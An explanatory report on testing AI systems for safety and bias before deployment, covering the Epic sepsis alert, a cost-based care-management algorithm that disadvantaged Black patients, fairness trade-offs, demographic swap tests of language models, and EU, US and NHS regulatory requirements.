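# Building safety and fairness into AI before deployment in healthcare, finance and defence

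## What alignment means in a hospital, a bank and an armed force

Hospitals, banks and armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to help make decisions about people. Hospital software estimates which patients are about to get sicker, banks score loan applicants, and military analysts use image-recognition software to find vehicles and buildings in aerial footage. These organisations answer to regulators, courts and the public for what their systems do, so they have a strong reason to check for unsafe or biased outputs before anyone relies on a system.

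In AI research, alignment usually means getting a system to do what its designers intend. Regulated organisations need a wider definition, so alignment here means how well a system's behaviour meets the requirements of its users, the people it affects and the law. A loan model that predicts who will repay may do exactly what the bank and its lending staff want, but it is misaligned if it rejects one ethnic group at a rate a court would find unlawful.

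Pre-deployment evaluation is testing a system before its outputs affect real patients, customers or military operations. Validation is checking that a model works for its intended purpose, on data or in places that its developers did not use to build it. Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify relying on the system for a stated use. It applies only to that use, so evidence that a model can rank emergency patients by risk does not show that it can safely decide who goes home.

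### Two ways to fail

A system can fail because it has the wrong target or because it performs poorly on the right one. Developers usually end up with the wrong target because they need something they can measure. Databases don't directly record which patients needed help, for example, so developers train the model on a proxy label, a measurable quantity that stands in for what users want to know. If the proxy is a poor match, making the model more accurate only makes it better at predicting the wrong thing, and tests that use the same proxy won't reveal the problem. Poor performance on the right target is easier to deal with, since ordinary testing exposes it and better data or a better model may fix it. *AI as an intervention*, a paper on developing medical AI, recommends working backward from the patient outcome a hospital wants to the task the model should learn.

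One widely used hospital tool has failed in both ways, and researchers have studied it closely enough to show how.

### The Epic sepsis alert

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Early treatment improves survival, but the symptoms are vague enough that doctors often miss it. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose electronic record software runs in a large share of US hospitals, released a sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals switched on. The model gives every inpatient a score from 0 to 100, updates it about every 15 minutes, and alerts staff when it passes a threshold the hospital has chosen.

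Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the scores against what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. With an alert threshold of 6, the stays divide like this:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
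| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system detects, here 843 of 2,552, or 33%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the system correctly does not flag, here 29,775 of 35,903, or 83%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 843 of 6,971, or 12%. The system missed 1,709 patients who had the condition and wrongly flagged 6,128 who did not.

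A specificity of 83% may sound respectable next to a positive predictive value of 12%, but both come from the same table. The gap exists because sepsis is uncommon. Positive predictive value depends on prevalence (how common the condition is) as well as on the model:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

At Michigan's sensitivity and specificity, a third of alerts would be correct if the prevalence were 20%, but about 4% would be if it were 2%. A vendor's predictive value is therefore of little use to a hospital unless the hospital's patients are similar to those in the vendor's tests.

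Even the count of 843 cases caught overstates how useful the tool was, because clinicians had already given most of those patients timely antibiotics. The alert might have helped only the 183 who had not received them. To find those patients, the hospital would have had to respond to 6,971 alerts, or about 38 per patient.

Researchers often summarise a model's performance across all thresholds with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For a sepsis model, this is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis got a higher score than one who did not. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team got 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies and found a similar figure, 0.65.

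### What the model had learned to predict

Much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from how each defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the 2021 study, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Singh described the result as a model of sepsis "recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians". The tool was therefore trained on cases that doctors had caught, although its purpose was to find the ones they miss. Singh's objection was that Epic's definition was not the one that matters to patients; he did not accuse the company of botching its analysis.

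A second Michigan team tested how much this mattered, using the scores of 77,000 hospitalised adults. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole stay. That fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they counted only scores from before doctors ordered a blood culture, a test they request when they already suspect infection. The model seems to have relied on signs in the record that doctors already suspected infection. The 87% figure would have passed most reviews, and a hospital could not have told from it that the model's predictions were close to chance before doctors ordered the test.

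### Version 2

These results are partly out of date. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses a different kind of model, can be tuned on each hospital's own records, and learns from a clinical definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3 (signs of organ damage around the time of a suspected infection). *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed the new version through 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. The new version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the study counted only scores from before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. Correcting the target appears to have helped a good deal, but the kind of model and the local tuning also changed, and the study cannot separate their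 effects.

Most alerts are still wrong, as only 13% to 26% of alerted patients had sepsis when the threshold at each site was set to catch 60% of cases. The score needed to reach that 60% was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. The model also cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, which removed 30% of sepsis cases from the analysis at Michigan. A threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases therefore catches about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

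A model's measured performance also depends on which scores are counted. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 without local tuning at three hospitals in the Boston area. When they counted only each patient's highest score, as is usual, the model had an AUROC of 0.86 and produced about six false alerts for each true one. When they counted every score as it arrived, which is closer to what a nurse experiences, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for each true one. Hospitals often respond to false alerts by muting repeats for some hours, as Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend. In the Boston data, an eight-hour mute lowered the AUROC to 0.53, probably because early false alerts silenced later true ones. Local tuning would likely have improved these numbers, but a hospital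 that plans to mute alerts should test the model with muting in place.

There is no settled definition of sepsis either. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three official definitions to the same 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group. They found 5,832, 3,881 or 2,366 cases depending on the definition, and the prediction model's AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94.

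By Epic's count, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 as of August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

### Calibration and subgroups

A model can rank patients well and still give misleading numbers. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match what happens, so about 20% of the patients it puts at 20% risk turn out to have the condition. Epic's score does not work this way. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk, and at their hospitals the threshold that best balanced detected cases against false alarms was only 9 out of 100. A doctor could easily misread a 9 as a 9% risk and conclude that the patient is probably fine.

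Averages can also hide large differences between groups of patients, so evaluators work out the same measures separately by age, sex, race and so on. This is subgroup performance. In the Boston study version 2 had an overall sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 88%, and very different results by age:

| Age | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 35% | 99% | 23% |
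| 34 to 69 | 59% | 91% | 16% |
| Over 69 | 67% | 68% | 14% |

Because everyone had the same alert threshold, about two-thirds of the young patients with sepsis got no alert, while about a third of the older patients without sepsis got a false one. The 35% sensitivity for young patients is a rough figure because only 54 of them had sepsis. Differences by race were smaller, with sensitivity between 57% and 63%. In the larger study of four health systems, Wong, Currey and colleagues found no sign that the model worked unusually well or badly for any group after accounting for how common sepsis was in each group.

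That is only partly reassuring, because the larger study counts a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If doctors tend to overlook sepsis in some group, the overlooked patients would go into the data as healthy, and an audit that used those records as its labels would not reveal the problem.

### Why test early, and what early tests miss

The simplest argument for testing before deployment is that some harm cannot be undone. Dutta and colleagues cite research that links each hour of delay in treating sepsis to a 4% rise in mortality. A wrongful air strike cannot be reversed either. Liability also builds up while a flawed model is in use. A bank that discovers after a year that its model discriminates must answer to the applicants it rejected during that year, and correcting the model does not help them.

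Withdrawing a tool is also harder than it looks, and even testing it properly gets difficult once staff have built their routines around it. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have liked to run both versions of the sepsis model silently, side by side, before letting either one trigger alerts, but they could not because the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care.

But some failures appear only in use. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts before and after COVID-19 arrived. Within about three weeks of the first case, the share of patients who triggered an alert each day had risen from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and many had COVID-19, which did not exist when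 Epic built the model. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained. The study did not measure whether the extra alerts were accurate, but no test in 2018 could have included patients from the pandemic. When a change in the population changes a model's performance, it is called dataset shift.

A test on stored data also leaves out how people react to the system. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead a doctor to treat a patient because of a false alert, or to relax because there was no alert. In the 2021 Michigan data, 6.6% of all patients had sepsis, and among those with no alert the figure was still 5.4%. The absence of an alert did almost nothing to rule out sepsis, but a busy clinician could easily assume that it did. Alert fatigue is the opposite problem, in which staff see so many false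 alarms that they start ignoring the true ones. Both are reasons to be wary when an organisation offers "a human makes the final decision" as its main safeguard. That may be a good safeguard, but somebody has to test the human and the machine together.

### The stages of evaluation

Each kind of test misses some problems, so researchers recommend running several in order. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a paper on choosing heart drugs, lists six steps that would suit most clinical AI. These steps can be grouped into five stages.

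Retrospective testing runs the model on old records, first from the place that built it and then from other places and later periods. It is cheap and puts no one at risk, but it can give a badly wrong estimate of live performance. Old records are tidier than the data in a working hospital, and they may contain information that would not be available when the model has to make its prediction.

In silent running, also called shadow mode, the model works on live data while staff see none of its output. *Artificial intelligence for vascular minimally invasive surgery* describes a silent trial by Kwong and colleagues, whose model had an AUROC of 0.90 in development but 0.50, no better than chance, when it first ran silently. They found and fixed the problems, and later silent runs gave 0.85 and 0.91. Without the silent trial, the failing model would have been used on patients. Dutta and colleagues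 also ran their study silently, before their hospitals had decided whether to use the sepsis alert. Practice is uneven, however, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals oversee AI after development, reports that there is no formal guidance on how to run a silent trial.

Detecting automation bias requires supervised use, in which a limited group of staff work with the model while others watch how often the group follows, overrules or misreads it. Silent running cannot reveal this bias because staff don't see the model's output.

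A trial then compares outcomes for people treated with and without the system, ideally assigned at random. Only this stage shows directly whether the system helps people. Accuracy is a weak substitute. The four-system study of version 2 covered more than 200,000 visits, but Wong, Currey and colleagues state that they did not design it to find out whether the alert saves lives.

Monitoring continues for as long as the system is in use, to catch events like the COVID-19 surge, when nurses at Michigan gave the warning. Monitoring also needs someone with the authority to switch the system off.

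### Who has to check

No general law requires an organisation to go through all five stages. Whether it needs outside approval depends on the sector and the country, and the organisation itself is responsible for much of the checking.

| Sector | Main checks before use in the United States | When the EU AI Act's high-risk duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI medical devices before sale; hospitals choose and check their own tools | 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices that need outside assessment |
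| Banking | Bank staff independent of the developers check models; bank supervisors can examine their work | 2 December 2027 for AI that scores people's creditworthiness |
| Defence | The military tests and approves its own systems; senior officials review certain autonomous weapons | None: the Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes |

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, came into force in 2024 and sorts systems by risk. High-risk systems must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight, and the oversight rules mention automation bias. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and access to essential services, were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved them to December 2027 and delayed those for AI inside regulated products by a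 year, to August 2028. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the change took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards, which tell companies in detail how to comply, were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

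The same regulation makes it easier to test how well a system performs for different groups. Such tests require knowing who belongs to which group, and European privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnicity or health. The AI Act already let the makers of high-risk systems process such data to find and correct bias, where strictly necessary and under safeguards. The amendment extends this permission to the organisations that use those systems, and to makers and users of other AI.

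It also leaves a large gap, because a high-risk system already in use when the duties begin falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but a private bank that introduces a credit model in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could keep using it without ever meeting the high-risk requirements.

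## A hospital algorithm that measured cost instead of need

Epic's first sepsis model had a badly chosen label and also ranked patients poorly, but a proxy label can do harm even when a model predicts it well. The best-documented case is a commercial algorithm that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted medical spending accurately, and for that reason it passed over Black patients who were sicker than the white patients it selected.

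### What the algorithm was for

Many US health systems run care management programmes for people with complicated illnesses. Patients in these programmes get dedicated nurses, help coordinating their treatment and extra primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to pick the patients who seem likely to benefit most. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) cites industry estimates that such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

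The team obtained the scores one such algorithm gave patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, along with the patients' medical records and insurance claims. The main sample had 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured. The hospital automatically put forward for the programme anyone who scored above the 97th percentile, and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

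The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs, but not race. It predicted the patient's total medical spending in the following year, and the hospital treated the prediction as a measure of how much care the patient would need.

Spending seemed a reasonable proxy for need because sicker people usually cost more, insurers record costs carefully, and saving money was one of the programme's aims. Predicting cost was also standard across the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

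### Accurate on cost, wrong on need

A score is calibrated across two groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. In symbols, with R for the score, Y for the outcome and E for the average:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

Whether the algorithm passed this test depended on the outcome chosen as Y. It roughly passed when Y was the following year's spending. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059.

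The algorithm failed when its scores were compared with patients' health. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

Both results hold because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year. Their bills were lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. The study could not establish why, but it cites earlier research on transport, work and childcare, distrust of doctors, and unequal treatment by doctors. Given that gap, in the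 paper's words, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose a model predicts next year's spending as $1,500 for each chronic condition plus 60% of last year's spending, and every prediction turns out to be exactly right. A hospital enrols everyone whose predicted spending is at least $12,000.

| Patient | Chronic conditions | Last year's spending | Predicted and actual spending | Enrolled? |
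|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | $12,000 | $13,200 | Yes |
| B | 4 | $8,000 | $10,800 | No |
| C | 3 | $13,000 | $12,300 | Yes |

Patients A and B are equally sick, but B has no car and missed several specialist appointments, so B's bills were lower. The hospital turns B away and enrols C, who is healthier than B. B, who has four conditions, would need a fifth to get in. The model predicted each patient's costs correctly, so a test of its accuracy would not reveal the problem.

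To estimate how much this mattered at the real hospital, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients on either side were equally sick. The Black share of patients automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No repaired algorithm has reached this benchmark, since the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model has to predict.

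Black patients were much sicker on average than white patients, with 1.9 active conditions compared with 1.2. They made up 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those put forward, but given how sick they were, their share should have been larger still. A hospital that compared only selection rates might have concluded that the algorithm favoured them.

Doctors did little to correct the problem, although they saw extra information from each patient's records and could depart from the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Picking those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%.

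### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. None of the models used race. The table shows who scored in the top 3% and that group's share of all patients' costs and illnesses.

| What the model predicted | Black share of top 3% | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
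|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of selected patients. The selected patients as a group then accounted for less of the total spending but almost as much of the avoidable spending, which is the part a care programme can hope to reduce. Even a hospital that cared mostly about money therefore had little reason to prefer predicting total cost.

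The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3.7 million patients, and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers suggested a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. Changing the label while keeping the rest of the training process the same cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

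The new labels are still proxies. A count of chronic conditions includes only those that have been diagnosed, so a patient who rarely sees a doctor may look healthier than they are. The count also doesn't measure how much a patient would gain from the programme, which is what the hospital most needs to know. Hospitals assume that the sickest patients gain most, but none of these models tests that assumption.

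### An audit that would have caught it

The hospital could have found the problem before it relied on the scores, using records it already had. The audit would go like this:

1. State the real target in plain words. "High-risk patients" is too vague, because it could mean at risk of a large bill. "Patients whose health is likely to get worse without extra help" is better.
2. Compare the label with that target. Ask how someone could need care without generating spending, then check whether equally sick people in different groups cost the same. The $1,801 gap would have appeared here, before anyone had trained a model.
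3. Test within groups. Run the model on old records and compare the health of Black and white patients who have the same score. Use several measures of health, including laboratory results, since any single one may share the label's faults.
4. Retrain the model on other plausible labels and see who is selected under each. If the overall accuracy is similar but the patients are very different, the choice of label needs a decision from doctors and managers as well as data scientists.

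A hospital can compare groups at the same score using only the scores and its own data. Outside researchers can rarely do this for commercial algorithms because they lack access to the scores and the data. Retraining the algorithm is harder because it requires the vendor's cooperation or staff who can build a substitute model.

### Why leaving out race does not help

The algorithm's makers had taken the obvious precaution of removing race from its inputs. Kusner and Loftus call this approach "fairness through unawareness" in a 2020 comment in *Nature*, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. They object that the remaining data usually reflect past discrimination. Other inputs may also reveal race indirectly, as a person's address often does in the United States.

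The cost algorithm could give Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients without inferring race, because it was trained to predict bills and Black patients' past and future bills were both lower. Putting race back in would have changed little, since Black and white patients with the same score already cost about the same. Deleting race from the hospital's records would have been worse, because it would have made the audit impossible.

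### When fairness measures conflict

Even with a good label, a hospital has to decide what treating groups equally means. It might want alerts to be equally reliable in every group, which means equal positive predictive value. Or it might want equal error rates, so that in every group sick people are equally likely to be missed and healthy people are equally likely to be wrongly flagged.

This became a public argument over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica showed that the tool's error rates differed by race and called it discriminatory. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the scores were calibrated. Both could be right, because equal error rates and calibration generally conflict when the base rate (another name for prevalence) differs between groups.

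The conflict follows from the formula for positive predictive value. Rearranged, with b for the base rate, it gives the share of healthy people who are wrongly flagged:

False positive rate = sensitivity × [b ÷ (1 − b)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV]

If two groups have the same sensitivity and the same PPV but different values of b, their false positive rates have to differ. Here is an example with 1,000 patients in each group:

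| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 100 |
| Correct alerts | 120 | 60 |
| False alerts | 120 | 60 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 60% |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 15% (120 of 800) | 6.7% (60 of 900) |

An alert is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and a sick patient is equally likely to get one. Yet a healthy person in group 1 is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in group 2. The hospital could raise group 2's false-alert rate to 15% by allowing 135 false alerts there, but then only 31% of that group's alerts would be correct.

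Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version of this for risk scores. Suppose a group has N people, of whom μ have the condition. If the scores are calibrated probabilities, they add up to μ. Now suppose that people with the condition have the same average score, γ, in both groups. Together they account for μγ of the total, which leaves μ(1 − γ) for the N − μ healthy people. The healthy people's average score is therefore

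μ(1 − γ) ÷ (N − μ)

This can be equal across the two groups only if the base rates, μ/N, are the same or the model predicts perfectly (γ = 1). Outside these two cases, *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) says "you can't have it all", and neither case is likely in a hospital.

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) offers a partial solution by separating the score from the decision that someone makes with it. The paper shows that calibrated scores can sometimes be used to make decisions with equal error rates, and it does this on the COMPAS data. The arithmetic above still applies, however. If the base rates differ and the decisions have equal error rates, a positive decision will be correct more often in one group than in the other.

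So someone has to choose a fairness measure, and the choice should depend on what happens to the people the model flags. For a care programme with few places, the worst outcome is that a sick person misses out, so it makes sense to compare how sick people from different groups are at the same score. False positives matter more if an alert leads to a risky procedure. Banks face a similar choice when they test loan models for discrimination. But no measure makes up for a bad label. The care-management algorithm was well calibrated for spending, but spending didn't accurately reflect how much care patients needed.

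### Swapping the patient's identity

A language model can answer many kinds of medical question, so it often has no single score or label to audit. Researchers instead give the model the same case several times, vary only the description of the patient, and see whether the answer changes.

In a 2024 preprint, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues did this with 500 invented emergency cases. Each case had one version with no demographic details and 23 that described the patient by race, income, housing, gender or sexual orientation. Nine models answered four multiple-choice questions about each version: how urgent the case was, what tests to run, whether to admit the patient, and whether the patient needed a mental health assessment.

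The differences were largest for mental health. GPT-4o, for example, was 73% more likely to recommend an assessment when the text said the patient was homeless. Only two of the nine models showed significant differences on urgency, and these were about 3%. Some of the smaller results may be due to chance, because comparing 23 groups with the control on four questions and nine models takes 828 comparisons, and about 40 would pass the usual test of significance even if the models had no bias.

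The team published a larger version in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. It used 1,000 cases, half of them real according to TechTarget, with 32 versions of each, and produced 1.7 million answers. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that this time the main patterns held up after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The models recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients. They steered Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients more often towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments. Mental health recommendations were six or seven times as frequent for some LGBTQIA+ groups.

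The models in the preprint date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them, so the exact figures are a poor guide to a system that a hospital might buy now. Researchers still use the method. Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, applied it to 100 invented emergency cases and varied the amount of clinical detail as well as the patient's description. Varying the detail is useful because a model given few medical facts may rely more on the patient's demographics. *Same child, different risk* looks for demographic bias in how models explain a child's obesity. Researchers testing a chatbot's advice on medical emergencies have also varied patients' demographic details.

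Results on one task may not carry over to another. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models on writing teaching cases, diagnosis, treatment and assessing patients' needs, and found that the biases changed with the task and the model. Baichuan was more likely than the other two to leave ethnic minorities out of its teaching cases. Qwen recommended transferring uninsured patients more often and rated women as needing less pain medication. A hospital therefore needs to test the specific model it plans to use on the task that model will perform.

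### What a swap test can show

A swap test changes only the patient's description, so any consistent difference in the answers must come from that change. The test is also cheap, puts no patients at risk, and is easy to repeat whenever the developer updates the model.

But a difference in advice is not always a mistake. A doctor might reasonably admit a homeless patient whom they would otherwise send home to rest, so a model that does the same may be giving good advice. It is much harder to defend ordering more scans for someone because they are rich. To tell justified differences from unjustified ones, researchers need doctors to judge the right answer for each version of the patient, which a comparison with an unlabelled control patient does not provide. It is also hard to tell whether a higher urgency rating for Black patients is harmful without knowing which rating was correct.

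The test can also miss serious bias. Kusner and Loftus warn that changing a name captures only a small part of what ethnicity involves, so such experiments can underestimate discrimination. The care-management algorithm, for example, did not use race, so changing a patient's race in the record would have left every score the same, and the algorithm would have passed a swap test. The bias was in the spending histories, which a swap test holds constant.

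Finally, these studies measure what a model recommends in a multiple-choice test, not whether a doctor would follow the recommendation or whether the patient would be worse off as a result. Real notes may also mention a patient's income or sexuality less prominently than the test cases do, or leave it out. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* describes plans to follow the *Nature Medicine* study with simulations of longer clinical conversations and pilots in hospitals, which would come closer to measuring these effects. For now, a large difference in a swap test is a good reason to investigate a model before using it, but it does not estimate how many patients the model would harm.

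### What US law requires

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule (Federal Register, 2024) that requires the organisations it covers to take steps to identify and reduce discrimination when they use "patient care decision support tools" (The Salus Group, *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*). A hospital that uses such a tool has this duty even if another company built it.

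Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* notes that the definition includes paper triage flowcharts as well as software, provided the tool supports clinical decisions that affect patient care. The law firm's examples include tools that determine who is eligible for certain care, so an algorithm that selects patients for a care programme would probably count.

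The duty is still in force in late 2026. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the rule that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. The official notice of that decision in the Federal Register (2026) does not list the provision on decision support tools among those affected, and it confirms that the rest of the rule stands.

How strictly HHS will enforce it is less clear. In July 2026 HHS removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, an older civil rights law that covers race, colour and national origin. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule or model disadvantages a protected group, even if no one intended it. HHS will still consider statistical gaps as evidence of intentional discrimination, but it will no longer treat an unintended effect as a violation of Title VI.

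The change applies only to Title VI, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026), and the HHS announcement does not mention section 1557. But the care-management algorithm disadvantaged Black patients without using race and, as far as the evidence shows, without anyone intending it. It is therefore uncertain whether HHS would now act against a hospital that used a similar tool.

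## AI note-taking in the NHS and the safety case

Outside researchers found the faults in the sepsis and care-management tools when US hospitals were already relying on them. England's National Health Service (NHS) tries to find such faults earlier by asking for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. This method has come under strain because clinicians widely adopted AI scribes (software that writes up medical consultations) that did not meet NHS standards.

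### How a drafting error reaches a patient

An AI scribe records a consultation, transcribes it, and uses a language model to draft a note. Many scribes also draft letters or suggest the codes that doctors use to record diagnoses. The clinician is meant to correct the draft before saving it. Scribes are used to save time, and the UK government reported that in trials appointments were shorter and emergency departments could see more people.

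Errors can enter when the software transcribes speech or when the model summarises the transcript. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns that scribes may transcribe some accents poorly or record a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis.

If an AI-drafted note says a patient's chest sounded clear when the doctor never listened to it, the next doctor may see a normal result and not check the chest. If the note leaves out a penicillin allergy, a colleague may prescribe penicillin. Omissions like this are especially hard to spot because nothing on the page looks wrong. A wrong negation can be just as dangerous. For example, a doctor might tell a patient not to stop a blood thinner, but the letter home says to stop it, and the patient follows the letter.

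### The two standards

England has had clinical safety standards for health software since 2009, and the current versions date from 2018. DCB0129 applies to the maker and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys the software, such as a hospital or GP (family doctor) practice. Both are needed because the maker knows how it tested the product, while only the practice knows whether its doctors have time to check the notes.

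The two standards ask for similar work:

1. Appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with training in risk management.
2. Write a plan that says who will do the work and how much risk is acceptable.
3. Start a hazard log, a running record of the ways the system could cause harm, with the likelihood, severity and control of each.
4. Score each hazard on a matrix that combines severity and likelihood into a number from 1 to 5.
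5. Add controls and score the hazard again. What remains is the residual risk.
6. Write a safety case report that sets out the argument, the evidence and the residual risks.
7. Update the log and the report when the software changes or something goes wrong.

The maker must give its report to the organisation that deploys the product, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service, an NHS advice service. Under ISO 14971, the international risk standard for medical devices, the maker must disclose the residual risks but can keep the rest of its file private.

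### One hazard from start to finish

Here is an invented entry from the hazard log of a group of GP practices that handles 100,000 consultations a year.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The note omits a drug allergy that the patient mentioned |
| Possible harm | Another clinician prescribes the drug and the patient has a fatal reaction |
| Severity | Major |
| Likelihood and score before controls | Medium; 3 |
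| Maker's controls | Every draft has an allergy line, even if it only says "not mentioned"; the maker tests the scribe on consultations that include allergies |
| Practices' controls | The doctor must confirm the allergy line before saving; staff compare a sample of notes with transcripts each month |
| Likelihood and score after controls | Very low; 2 |

The severity is "major" because the scale reserves "catastrophic" for death or permanent injury to more than one patient. On the usual NHS matrix, a major hazard scores 2 if its likelihood is very low, 3 if low or medium, 4 if high, and 5 if very high. The *Clinical Referral clinical safety case report*, from another NHS project, treats 2 or less as broadly acceptable and 3 as acceptable only if further reduction is impractical. Much therefore depends on the safety officer's judgement that the likelihood is "very low", since "low" would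 leave the score at 3.

To justify those words, the officer has to estimate how often the controls will fail. Suppose patients mention an allergy that is missing from their records in 1 of every 50 consultations, the scribe omits it 1 time in 20, and doctors catch half of the omissions:

100,000 × 1/50 × 1/20 × 1/2 = 50 notes a year with a missing allergy

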